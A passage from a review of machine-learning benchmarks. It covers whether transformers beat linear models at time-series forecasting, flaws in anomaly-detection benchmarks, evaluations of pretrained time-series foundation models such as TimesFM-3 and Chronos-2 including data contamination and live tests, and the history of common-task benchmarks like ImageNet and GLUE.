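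| Power equipment (ETTh1) | 0.469 | 0.472 | 0.440 | 0.449 |
| Power equipment (ETTh2) | 0.412 | 0.605 | 0.394 | 0.379 |

PatchTST clearly improved on the older transformers and, unlike them, benefited from longer inputs. Its lead over linear models was smaller. On the electricity, traffic and weather data, its error was 7% to 14% below that of the better linear variant when forecasting 96 steps ahead, but only 0.5% to 6.5% below it at 720 steps ahead.

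Nie and colleagues compared PatchTST with only one linear model, DLinear, which made some gains look larger. On ETTh2, PatchTST's error when forecasting 720 steps ahead was 37% lower than DLinear's but only 4% lower than NLinear's. Unlike DLinear, both PatchTST and NLinear correct for the level of each input window, so this correction probably explains more of PatchTST's advantage over DLinear than attention does.

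Removing parts of PatchTST suggests a similar conclusion. On the electricity data, forecasting 96 steps ahead, the model had an error of 0.205 when it neither used patches nor processed each series separately. Patches alone reduced the error to 0.196, separate processing alone to 0.136, and both together to 0.130. Most of the improvement thus came from separate processing, which the linear models already used. One of them, DLinear, had an error of 0.140.

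Nie and colleagues also pretrained PatchTST on the electricity data and then fine-tuned it on other datasets. Compared with training from scratch, this slightly reduced the error on weather at three of the four horizons but increased it on traffic at all four. Pretraining on one other dataset therefore did not reliably improve forecasts, but the experiment did not test pretraining on a much larger and more varied collection.

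Other researchers kept finding very small models that could compete. One was FITS, which applies one linear layer to the frequencies in a series and has roughly 10,000 to 50,000 weights. *Self-Supervised Learning for Time Series* (2024), a review of FITS, lists a lower error for it than for PatchTST on weather at all four horizons and a higher one on traffic.

Researchers agree less on why attention adds so little, but two proposed explanations both imply that the weakness can be fixed. Ilbert, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *SAMformer*, attribute it to training. Their transformer could represent the right answer to a simple linear problem, but training did not find it. A small transformer avoided the bad solutions when they used a training method that favors solutions where small changes to the weights barely increase the error. Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, attribute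 the weakness to the way forecasting transformers turn readings into lists of numbers before applying attention. They gradually converted several transformers into plain fully connected networks and found that the attention blocks often already behaved like such networks.

### Attention on autoregressive series

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, ask whether attention would still be at a disadvantage if training worked perfectly. They assume that the series follows a stable autoregressive process, in which each value is a weighted sum of the last *p* values plus random noise:

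*x*(*t* + 1) = ρ(1)*x*(*t*) + … + ρ(*p*)*x*(*t* − *p* + 1) + noise

They also simplify attention by removing the exponential function that normally turns matches between queries and keys into weights. They then prove that the best single layer of this attention always has a higher expected squared error than the best linear formula. For normally distributed noise, the gap is at least *c*/*n*, where *n* is the number of past values the model sees and *c* is a positive constant.

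When *p* = 1, the best forecast is the latest value times a fixed number, ρ. The attention layer also multiplies the latest value by a number, but it has to compute that number from averages over the input window, such as the average product of neighbouring values. These averages vary by chance from window to window, so the multiplier does too, and this variation causes the gap. With more past values, the averages vary less and the gap shrinks.

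Much of the result follows from the choice of data, because no method can beat the right weighted sum when a series is a weighted sum of its past plus noise. The new finding is that attention falls short of that sum by a calculable amount. The proof compares both models on one process at a time. If ρ differed from series to series, a single fixed formula would be wrong for most of them, while a multiplier computed from the window could adapt. A forecaster could refit the linear formula to each series, but would then face estimation errors too.

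In simulations, extra layers lowered the attention model's error towards that of the linear formula but never below it. Zhou and colleagues say they do not claim that transformers cannot forecast. They suggest that the exponential function, which is missing from this attention model, and the fully connected layers between attention layers may both help in practice.

They also show that forecasts collapse towards the series average when a model repeatedly uses its own predictions as input. An ideal forecaster would do the same on such data. If ρ is 0.8, a forecast ten steps ahead retains only 11% of the latest deviation from the average, and its expected squared error is already 99% of the series' variance. At 96 steps, practically nothing is left to predict. Long-range forecasting needs more persistent patterns, such as a trend or a daily cycle, which Zeng and colleagues suggest a linear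 model can already capture.

*Curse of Attention* (2024) offers another theoretical account, in which training leaves some important inputs with low attention weights. Zhou and colleagues criticise such analyses for relying on artificial assumptions.

### What a forecasting transformer represents

If the standard datasets contain little beyond trends and cycles, a transformer trained on them should have little to represent internally. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, looked for signs of this in PatchTST. Language models appear to use superposition, storing more features than they have internal dimensions by letting the features overlap. Researchers look for these features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the model's internal activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Enlarging the dictionary for a language model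 tends to reveal more distinct features.

Yıldırım trained single-layer versions of PatchTST on eight datasets, then replaced the internal layer's output with a dictionary's reconstruction of it and measured the effect on the forecasts. The dictionaries had from half to four times as many entries as the internal layer had numbers. The largest and smallest dictionaries differed by only 0.2% in forecast error on average. Amplifying the ten most active entries fivefold also changed the forecasts little.

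This suggests that a model can do well on these datasets without packing many features into a small space, which would help explain why linear models remain competitive. The evidence is weaker for traffic and ETTh2, where the one-layer model's errors were 5% to 8% and 5% to 16% higher, respectively, than those of the published three-layer PatchTST. The two models performed about equally well on weather and electricity. Yıldırım attributes the gaps to less tuning, but having fewer layers may also have contributed. The study examined only the fully connected part of the network, so it could have missed structure in the attention part.

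### The standard long-horizon benchmark

The transformer papers and many of the re-tests use the same few datasets and forecast the same 96 to 720 steps. The Informer paper popularized this protocol. Abdelmalak (2025), in *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting*, points out that most studies also give the models they compare 96 past steps as input, a choice researchers have rarely examined.

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, tested whether small changes alter the rankings under this protocol. They tuned DLinear, PatchTST and three newer networks on 14 datasets, with up to 40 trials per search, and trained more than 3,500 networks. Published papers had presented most of these models as clear winners. One of the models, TimeMixer, reportedly had the lowest squared error in 94% of comparisons with shared settings.

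In the re-test, the average ranks for squared error ranged from 2.93 to 3.21. Five equally good models would each average 3. Brigato and colleagues then showed how easily a different winner could emerge:

- **Datasets.** A network called iTransformer had an average error of 0.57, well ahead of TimeXer at 0.71. Without a single dataset of brain signals, the figures were 0.48 and 0.49.
- **Horizons.** On six of the datasets, dropping the 336-step forecasts from the average put DLinear first. Dropping the 720-step forecasts put iTransformer first, and dropping either of the shorter horizons put TimeXer first.
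- **Tuning.** Tuning DLinear on the weather data, including its input length, reduced its error at 96 steps from 0.198 to 0.168. Several papers had compared their new models with an untuned DLinear at about 0.196.

Brigato and colleagues also built a model, iPatch, which had the best average rank of the six models. A Friedman test, which checks whether differences in rank are larger than chance would produce, gave a p-value of 0.95, so there was no evidence of a real difference between the models. iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets, which they count as significant, but with 15 pairs of models to compare, one result that strong could easily be luck. Still, 14 datasets are too few to rule out small but real differences.

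The same team later extended the experiment to eight models and about 5,000 networks in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), and reached the same conclusion. Neither the team's five-model comparison nor the one by Zeng and colleagues included boosted trees, so they help assess claims for particular network designs but provide little evidence about whether networks or trees forecast better.

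Even a stable ranking might be based on the wrong measure. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, argue that researchers now treat small reductions in average error as the goal of forecasting. The usual measures compare the forecast and the outcome one time step at a time. Suppose electricity demand rises by 10 units for a single hour. A forecast that predicts the rise an hour late is wrong by 10 twice, so its total squared error is 200. A flat forecast that misses the rise has an error of only 100, although a grid operator might find the mistimed forecast more useful.

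Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto propose also checking whether forecasts preserve trends and seasonal patterns, and whether they lead to better decisions. They recommend reporting how errors vary between stretches of a series, since a few sudden shifts can dominate an average. Newer benchmarks have more datasets, but *It's TIME* (2026) criticizes them for mostly reusing previously released data and still relying on one coarse score per dataset. The reuse matters especially for pretrained forecasters, which may have seen the data in training.

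### Anomaly detection and one-line solutions

Engineers often use time series to check whether a machine is behaving abnormally, a task called anomaly detection. Papers had reported high scores for neural networks on this task too. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined the most popular test data, which came from Yahoo, NASA and the company Numenta, along with a collection of server records called OMNI.

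Many of the anomalies turned out to be trivial to find. Wu and Keogh call a problem trivial if one line of basic code can solve it. For the Yahoo data, they used rules of this form:

flag time *t* if |*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − 1)| > *u* · *M* + *c* · *S* + *b*

where *M* and *S* are the average and standard deviation of recent jumps, *u* is 0 or 1, and *c* and *b* are constants. Rules like this solved 316 of the 367 series (86%), which is comparable to the results of most papers that used the data. For 193 of them, a fixed threshold on the jump was enough.

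Wu and Keogh searched for the best constants separately for each series, with the correct answers available, so the 86% isn't a fair estimate of how well a one-line detector would do on new data. It does show that the anomalies are so obvious that a high score can't demonstrate a need for a complex network. The rules solved 272 of the 300 synthetic series but only 44 of the 67 real ones.

They found three other problems:

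- **Too many anomalies.** In some NASA series, more than half of the test data is one long anomaly, although real faults are rare.
- **Wrong labels.** A series of New York taxi trips has five labelled anomalies. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserved a label, including Independence Day and a large protest. A detector that found these would lose points for false alarms. The anomaly labelled as the city's marathon was really caused by the clocks changing that day.
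- **Anomalies near the end.** Some machines ran until they failed, so a detector that always flags the last reading has a good chance of being right.

These flaws make published rankings unreliable, whichever method they favor. Wu and Keogh knew of no paper with strong, reproducible evidence that deep learning beat much simpler methods at this task, but they added that it may still be competitive. In one example, a network and an older method that looks for the most unusual stretch of a series both found an abnormal heartbeat. After Wu and Keogh added noise, only the older method found it. This example illustrates a weakness in the network, but it uses only one recording and can't settle which approach is better.

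Wu and Keogh's replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, puts exactly one anomaly in each test series, and the detector has to locate it. The score is the share of series in which it does so correctly. Some anomalies are natural, and a second recording confirms them. For example, an electrocardiogram shows which beat in a pulse signal was abnormal. Others are artificial but realistic, such as one step by a patient's weak left foot inserted into a recording of the right foot. Wu and Keogh asked hundreds of research groups for data and received none.

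The archive avoids most of the old problems, but each of its series comes from a single sensor. A fault in a machine with many sensors may show up only in how their readings relate to one another, which a test on single series can't measure. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) notes this limit and reports that reliable, difficult test data is still severely lacking. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024), a benchmark newer than the archive, is aimed at industrial use.

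## Time-series foundation models and their tests

Pretraining PatchTST on one electricity dataset did not reliably improve its forecasts on other datasets. Developers have since pretrained transformers on far larger and more varied collections of time series. On a leading benchmark, the best of these time-series foundation models cut error by about half relative to a seasonal naive forecast, while automatic ARIMA cuts it by about a quarter. But much of the public data used to test forecasts also appears in the models' training data, so researchers have built new tests to check whether the models are really more accurate.

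### How TimesFM-3 makes a forecast

Google released TimesFM-3, a transformer with 330 million weights, in August 2026. Suppose a shop has 320 days of ice-cream sales, along with a calendar of past and planned promotions, and wants a forecast for the next 28 days. The model works in five steps:

1. **Normalisation.** It rescales each series, much as PatchTST does. If sales average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, a day with 90 sales becomes 2. It also removes a straight-line trend from strongly trending series.
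2. **Patching.** It cuts each series into patches of 32 points, so 320 days make ten patches, and turns every patch into a list of 1,280 numbers. A patch of the promotion calendar also includes the patches that follow it, because the shop knows its promotions in advance.
3. **Attention over time.** Each patch draws on earlier patches of the same series, but not on later ones.
4. **Attention across series.** Patches that cover the same days exchange information, so sales can draw on promotions. This step alternates with attention over time through the network's 20 layers.
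5. **Output.** The model fills in blank patches for all the future days at once and reverses the normalisation. For each day it gives nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and uses the median as its point forecast.

A manager who wants enough stock on nine days out of ten can order the 90% quantile of forecast demand. In an example from Jain and Sen, the forecast rises by about 20% on each planned promotion day, while a forecast based only on past sales repeats the weekly pattern. Earlier versions of TimesFM forecast one patch at a time, which let errors build up.

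The training data for TimesFM 3.0 contain more than a trillion time points. According to Google Research's documentation, *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, the data come from Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, Google search trends up to the end of 2022, synthetic series, and a training collection that accompanies the GIFT-Eval benchmark.

### How Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS differ

Amazon's Chronos-2 has 120 million weights and also works with patches, several related series and extra columns. TS-Arena, a live forecasting benchmark, lists it as an encoder-only model, meaning that each patch can use information from later patches as well as earlier ones. Saha and Shmakov (2026) reuse its scaling method in *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks*. After the usual normalisation, the method applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which changes small values little but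 compresses large ones. A value of 1 becomes 0.88 and a value of 100 becomes 5.3, so a single extreme value has less influence on the forecast.

TabPFN-TS turns a series into a table, as forecasters do for boosted trees, and treats future time steps as rows with missing labels. The original version passed these rows to TabPFN v2, which had never trained on a time series. Prior Labs trained TabPFN-3 further on synthetic series to make the 2026 version, TabPFN-TS-3, which can use up to 32,000 past time steps.

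### Standings on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench

GIFT-Eval contains over 144,000 series, according to its developer, Salesforce, and researchers usually report results on 97 tasks built from them. *fev-bench* (2025) has 100 tasks, 42 of which include extra columns. Some of the Amazon researchers who created it also worked on Chronos-2.

Both benchmarks compare forecasts with a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. A skill score of 50% means a model's error is, on average, half that of the seasonal naive forecast. The table shows Saha and Shmakov's published results for fev-bench, based on the models' quantile forecasts. They work at Walmart and built iAmTime, which can also take worked examples as input.

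| Method | Skill score | Average win rate | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| iAmTime | 51.6% | 75.9% | 1.8 s |
| Chronos-2 | 51.5% | 73.8% | 2.7 s |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 50.8% | 64.2% | 16.8 s |
| TiRex-2 | 49.5% | 68.0% | 1.4 s |
| Toto-2 (largest version) | 49.2% | 74.6% | 23.8 s |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 48.8% | 59.2% | 1,796 s |
| TabPFN-TS, original version | 46.6% | 50.6% | 726 s |
| Automatic ARIMA | 24.5% | 21.1% | 199 s |
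| Ensemble of statistical methods | 22.4% | 25.0% | 726 s |
| Seasonal naive | 0% | 6.7% | 2.3 s |

The pretrained models score close to one another and far above the statistical methods, though their lead is smaller on point forecasts. In a May 2026 comparison by Prior Labs, Chronos-2 had a skill score of 47.3% on quantile forecasts and 35.5% on point forecasts, while the statistical ensemble scored 20.2% and 15.7%. Chronos-2's error was therefore about 34% lower than the ensemble's on quantile forecasts and 23% lower on point forecasts. The ensemble also failed to finish 11 of the 100 tasks, which may have lowered its score.

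The original TabPFN-TS did almost as well as models that had trained on millions of real series. Pretraining therefore didn't require real series or a network designed for sequences, although the calendar columns provide some information about time. The approach is slow, however, and TabPFN-TS-3 took about 30 minutes on a typical task.

Saha and Shmakov did not test TimesFM-3. Jain and Sen report that it had the best average rank among pretrained models on three benchmarks, GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, for both point and quantile forecasts. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some outside support. They took real series from parts of GIFT-Eval and fev-bench and strengthened one feature at a time, such as the trend. TimesFM-3 had the lowest error of seven pretrained models for at least five of the eight features in every set of tasks.

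On GIFT-Eval, developers often report CRPS, an error measure for quantile forecasts, as a fraction of the seasonal naive forecast's error. Saha and Shmakov report 0.465 for iAmTime, which is 53.5% below the seasonal naive forecast's error. A smaller model, t0-alpha, scored 0.494 in a re-run for Towards Data Science. Its mean absolute scaled error (MASE), also relative to the seasonal naive forecast, was 0.724.

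First place on GIFT-Eval depends partly on which entries count. In spring 2026, IBM Research reported that one of its models led on point forecasts and another on quantile forecasts, each after excluding a different set of entries. By July, according to its developer, *RacineCast-1* ranked first with a fixed weighted average of four public models. Combining forecasts had also worked well in the M contests.

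### Contamination of the test data

A pretrained model can score too well if its training data include the values it is supposed to forecast. Related series can cause the same problem. A model trained on one city's electricity use during a heatwave has an unfair advantage in forecasting a neighbouring city's use for the same week.

With public data, it is hard to avoid testing a model on data it was trained on. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Meyer and colleagues of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 time-series foundation models. Only about 6% of the datasets were absent from every model's training data. An overlap of 0.1% between training and test data could shift the average percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

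fev-bench flags tasks that may overlap with a model's training data. These make up 28% of the tasks for Moirai-2.0 and 10% for TimesFM-2.5, but none for Chronos-2. Google also removed datasets that overlap with fev-bench from TimesFM-3's training data. Chronos-2's high score therefore can't come from a known overlap, but removing whole datasets does not rule out leakage through related series.

### A simulation with 7,200 new series

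Ebrahim and colleagues avoided the problem by generating their own data from nine known processes, including seasonal patterns, a sudden jump in level, growth that flattens out, and sales with many zeros. For each process they generated 200 series at each of four lengths, from 24 to 200 observations, and forecast the next 12 steps. TimesFM-3 cannot have memorised these series, though it may have trained on similar synthetic ones.

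They compared TimesFM-3 with five other methods: automatic ARIMA, automatic exponential smoothing, Theta, a combination of those three, and a seasonal naive forecast. For each of the 36 pairings of process and length, they divided each method's average MASE by the best method's average.

| Method | Median ratio to the best | Worst ratio to the best |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 |
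| Combination of three statistical methods | 1.11 | 3.00 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 |

TimesFM-3 was the best method in 16 of the 36 cases, and its error was never more than 1.31 times the lowest. The other pretrained models were less reliable. In a wider comparison, the error reached 2.18 times the lowest for TimesFM-2.5 and 2.75 times for Chronos-2.

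Automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing did worst on monthly data with only two years of history. They almost never selected a seasonal model, because two cycles were too few to estimate one. On these short histories, exponential smoothing had 2.7 times the error of the seasonal naive forecast, even on data generated by an exponential-smoothing process. Without the two-year cases, ARIMA's worst error ratio fell to 1.62.

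Part of TimesFM-3's worst-case advantage depends on this comparison with a seasonal naive forecast that knows the true period. In another version of the experiment, where the statistical methods had to test for seasonality first, ARIMA's worst ratio was 1.58 and TimesFM-3's was 1.55. ARIMA was no more accurate in its worst case, but the seasonal naive forecast had lost its advantage.

ARIMA did better than TimesFM-3 on longer seasonal series, with 21% to 24% lower error on data from a seasonal ARIMA process with at least four yearly cycles. Even the seasonal naive forecast beat TimesFM-3 on these series. Both methods used the fact that the data were monthly, while TimesFM-3 received only the raw numbers. When Ebrahim and colleagues added columns for the time of year, TimesFM-3's error rose in seven of eight cases.

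TimesFM-3 also did worse further into the future. Excluding the process with flattening growth, its worst ratio between 25 and 48 steps ahead was 1.80, compared with 1.41 for ARIMA. After that process had levelled off near 200, TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the last step. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 also wrongly forecast a decline.

On simulated intermittent demand, TimesFM-3 had a lower MASE than several methods designed for such data, but a forecast of zero sales every day did even better. About 70% of the values were zero, and forecasts near the median score best on MASE. A shop that followed either forecast would keep running out of stock. Averaging TimesFM-3's nine quantiles gave a more useful forecast, about as accurate as the average of past sales. The quantiles of past sales were also at least as accurate as the model's, so the model had no advantage over a simple summary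 of the history. However, the simulated sales had no pattern over time, so a model had nothing more to learn from them.

The simulation also tested the models' estimates of uncertainty. TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained the outcome 80% to 83% of the time on average, but 58% to 92% of the time in individual cases.

### Real series from M4 and after training

Ebrahim and colleagues also tested the models on 1,000 monthly series from the 2018 M4 contest. Without any tuning, TimesFM-3 scored 0.862 on M4's combined error measure, where lower is better. That was level with the specialised methods that ranked fifth to seventh in the contest, which scored between 0.858 and 0.864. The top four scored between 0.831 and 0.849, and automatic ARIMA scored 0.891. The sample consists of fairly long series, and TimesFM-3 may have been trained on some of them because M4 has been public for years.

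Data recorded after training are a cleaner test. In one such test, ARIMA and TimesFM-3 forecast 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026. ARIMA's average error (MASE) was 0.540 and TimesFM-3's was 0.607, but the difference was not statistically significant. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average, including short-term interest rates, which it predicted would keep falling much further after the cuts of 2024 than they did.

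### LiveHouse-TS: forecasts before the outcome exists

A live benchmark collects forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, so the test values cannot be in the training data. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 17 public datasets that update continuously, covering subjects such as river flow, air quality and bicycle hire. It scores models that join late only from the day they join.

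The main results cover June 2026 and the ten datasets with complete records. They compare eight pretrained models with four classical methods, and the table shows the average ranks of seven of these 12. The comparison does not include TimesFM-3.

| Method | Rank for point forecasts (squared error) | Rank for quantile forecasts (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
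| TiRex | 4.00 | 7.05 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |
| ARIMA | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| Seasonal naive | 9.00 | 10.00 |

All eight pretrained models except Toto-1.0 ranked ahead of ARIMA on point forecasts, and all except TimesFM-2.5 did on quantile forecasts. This supports the view that contamination doesn't explain all of their lead over classical methods. The CRPS comparison may exaggerate that lead, though, because when a method supplies only a point forecast, LiveHouse-TS scores it as if the forecast were completely certain.

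Chronos-2 ranks first on CRPS in three fixed benchmarks, followed by TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, but in June all three ranked behind the other five pretrained models. Wen and colleagues attribute this to differences in how well the models handle changing data. But in weekly CRPS rankings over the next four weeks, first place alternated between these three models and TabPFN-TS. One month of data from ten datasets is therefore too little to show which pretrained model is best.

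The models also made some of the same mistakes. When the Potomac River's flow dropped quickly, every forecast that Wen and colleagues plotted fell too slowly. Agreement among several pretrained models is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right.

### Predicting when sparse events happen

Some decisions depend only on when something will happen. For example, a repair visit costs about the same whether one part has failed or three. In *When, Not How Much*, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested whether 12 pretrained models, including TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2, can rank the next 64 days or hours by how likely each is to contain an event. They used five datasets with many zeros, including M5 sales and New York taxi pickups. They scored the rankings on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is a perfect one.

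The baselines were simple rankings, such as one based on how often events had happened on each day of the week. No model's point forecast improved on the simple ranking by more than 0.031 on any dataset. On M5, the simple ranking scored 0.043 and the best model added 0.013. On a second measure, the typical model did worse than the simple ranking on all five datasets.

Many models give the median as their point forecast, which is zero whenever an event has less than a 50% chance. Days with a 1% chance and a 49% chance therefore get the same forecast. Averaging the quantiles instead raised the largest improvement to 0.057. The median can't be the full explanation, because the models that don't use it did no better.

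Schoess and von Wangenheim then trained a simple linear classifier on the internal representations of six pretrained models, using records of past events. The classifier gave a better ranking than the model's own forecast in 29 of 30 comparisons. For five of the six models, pretrained weights also worked better than random ones in most comparisons. Pretraining had therefore produced useful information about events that was missing from the standard forecasts.

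LightGBM, trained directly on the past values of each series, lost to the best linear classifiers on three of the five datasets, but by 0.012 at most. On Wikipedia page views, all six classifiers did worse than LightGBM, typically by 0.115. Pretrained models thus had no consistent advantage over boosted trees once both had learned from past events. LightGBM might have done better with extra columns for holidays or recent averages, which forecasters usually add.

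### Where older methods remain competitive

Pretrained models have the clearest advantage over classical methods when histories are short and nobody has time to choose a model for each series. When Ebrahim and colleagues cut the M4 series to their last 24 months, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.046, compared with 1.096 for the combination of statistical methods and 1.175 for automatic ARIMA. With the full histories (median length 281 months), TimesFM-3 and the combination both scored 0.929 and ARIMA scored 0.939. Pretrained networks for tables likewise closed the gap first on small datasets.

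Older methods do not always run faster. In one timing test, TimesFM-3 took 47 milliseconds per series on an ordinary processor using 12 threads. Automatic ARIMA took about 2.4 seconds on one core, while Theta took 9 milliseconds. ARIMA is still a strong choice for a single long series with a stable seasonal pattern, and its few parameters are easier to inspect.

There is much less evidence on whether pretrained models have overtaken boosted trees in forecasting. The comparison by Saha and Shmakov, the simulation and LiveHouse-TS all leave out boosted trees. TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2 can use prices and promotions, as the leading boosted trees did in M5. But beating ARIMA on short, unrelated series does not show that they would beat a carefully prepared LightGBM model on a retailer's own data.

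## Histories and audits of benchmarks

Good shared benchmarks may have sped up work on images and text, because researchers improve what they can measure. Histories of machine learning offer evidence on whether benchmarks drove progress. Flawed benchmarks can make tree-based models or neural networks look better than they are. Audits, in which researchers inspect the datasets and repeat the experiments, show how much these flaws distort comparisons between the two.

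### The common task method

In a 2017 article, the statistician David Donoho makes the boldest claim for shared tests. He argues that machine learning has succeeded essentially in those fields that systematically used a common task framework, a term he takes from the linguist Mark Liberman. The framework has three parts:

- a public training dataset, with features and a label for each example
- competitors who all try to infer a rule for predicting the label
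- a referee who runs each rule on hidden test data and automatically reports its accuracy.

The method arose after a failure in machine translation. In the 1960s, John Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American research in the field and concluded that researchers had been more impressed by attractive theories of language than by actual translations. Funding nearly disappeared for decades. In the late 1980s, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, revived the field by setting a common task. A government standards institute kept the test data secret and scored the entries. DARPA later used the method for fingerprints, speech and many other tasks. According to Liberman, errors on such tasks fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a limit set by the task and the quality of the data. At 20% a year, errors halve in about three years.

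Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, adds the condition that competitors share their code. When anyone can rerun and modify the latest winning program within minutes, improvements build on one another. He also argues that neural networks were not essential to the progress of the past decade. Companies spent billions on them after 2012, and he thinks other methods would have improved similarly with the same investment. As evidence, he notes that older methods, applied to common tasks, had already taken face, fingerprint and voice recognition from poor to human-level performance.

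Organisers may set common tasks where progress already looks likely, so contests and success could go together without one causing the other. Contests also explain how fast errors fall better than they explain which method wins. They don't explain why networks lead on images and trees on tables, unless researchers put their effort into different methods for each. The pixel-shuffling experiments suggest that even a well-funded rival method for images would have needed a comparable assumption about neighbouring pixels.

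### ImageNet and GLUE

The ImageNet challenge, the best-known common task, followed an earlier yearly contest called PASCAL VOC but was far larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that PASCAL VOC had 20 kinds of object and 19,737 images in 2010, while the first ImageNet challenge, held the same year, had 1,000 kinds and about 1.46 million images. ImageNet's organisers paid online workers to label the photographs, and from 2011 they kept the test labels secret.

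A program could name five objects for each photograph, and made an error if none was right. The table gives the winning error rates listed in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A method that predates deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, a convolutional network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet, a convolutional network | 3.57% |
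| 2017 | SENet, a convolutional network | 2.25% |

A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on the same task. In 2012, another of the leading entries had an error rate of 27.0%, well behind AlexNet. The same evaluator scored both teams on the same hidden test images, so a convenient choice of data could not explain the difference. Researchers working on tables rarely had evidence this clear.

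Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) set up a common task for language in *GLUE*, which combines nine English tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers upload their predictions to a website, which scores them, mostly against private labels, and ranks each system by its average score.

The training sets for GLUE's nine tasks range from 634 examples to about 393,000. Wang and colleagues included small ones because they expected models that carried knowledge from one task to another to outperform models trained separately on each task. GLUE's design therefore favored pretraining. A benchmark of small tables could in principle have favored it too, but two tables may have no columns in common, whereas GLUE's tasks all use English words.

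Researchers likewise used ImageNet's photographs both for a contest and as a standard dataset for pretraining. We therefore can't use the histories of images and text to separate the effect of a shared test from that of shared training data.

### Many small tables and no referee

Researchers who work on tables have shared data. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) counts the UCI repository among the early public collections, and OpenML later let anyone upload a dataset. But the datasets tend to be small. The median dataset has 3,087 rows in McElfresh and colleagues' TabZilla benchmark and 16,679 rows in Grinsztajn and colleagues' benchmark.

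Research on tables mostly lacked an independent referee to score models. OpenML has a leaderboard for each task, but *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) found that the latest entries for most datasets are several years old. The labels are public, and each research group chooses its own datasets and scores its own models. In Donoho's terms, the field had shared data and increasingly shared code, but no common task.

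An ImageNet for tables would also have been hard to build. Every photograph is a grid of pixels, so one task can cover a thousand kinds of object. A table of loan applicants and a table of wine samples have different columns and different targets, so they remain separate tasks even in the same benchmark. Researchers can apply a better training method to a new table, but until recently they could not reuse the trained weights.

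Tables also received little attention during the rise of large pretrained models. Van Breugel and van der Schaar (2024), in *Why Tabular Foundation Models Should Be a Research Priority*, searched the titles and abstracts of the 7,296 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 15 (0.2%) mentioned tables together with foundation models or large language models, and some of these merely tested a language model on questions about tables. The search did not count papers on networks trained from scratch, so total interest in tables was higher.

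The lack of attention may itself be a result of the lag. Van Breugel and van der Schaar suggest that strong existing methods made new ones hard to publish, that large collections of tables appeared only recently, and that people can judge a generated picture or poem at a glance but not a generated table. Only the last reason is cultural. The other two, the strength of boosted trees and the lack of data, are alternative explanations for the gap itself, and either could have driven researchers elsewhere.

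### Contests in which networks still lagged

Common tasks were not enough for networks to catch up early in forecasting or on Kaggle. Forecasters had held open contests since 1982, but pure machine learning methods still did poorly in the M4 contest of 2018. Kaggle offered public training data, a fixed measure, hidden test labels and a leaderboard, and its users shared a great deal of code. GLUE's evaluation method came partly from Kaggle, which had been running contests on tables for years.

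Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data*, collected high-ranking solutions from ten Kaggle contests on tabular data held between 2013 and 2019. The best single model was a boosted-tree model in five of them and a neural network in two. The other three solutions combined so many models that none stood out. Both winning networks were built specially for their contests. The ten contests are not a random sample, but they show that neural networks did not automatically come out ahead in contests with independent scoring and a leaderboard.

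Researchers worked on the same ImageNet task for eight years, whereas a Kaggle contest usually lasts a few months and the next one brings new data. A defender of the benchmark explanation could argue that Kaggle contests were therefore too short, but Kaggle's users did carry scripts, ways of constructing columns, and better tree programs from one contest to the next. Shared contests may thus have sped up progress on whichever method was already ahead, which on tables was boosted trees.

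Another reply is that neither the forecasting contests nor Kaggle supplied a large dataset from which learning carried over to other tasks. A network trained on one bank's anonymous columns has learned little that helps with an insurer's. Van Breugel and van der Schaar point out that none of the tabular benchmark studies they reviewed had tried training on truly large and diverse collections. This reply fits the evidence better, but if it is right, shared tests were not enough, and progress also required transferable training data or some substitute for it.

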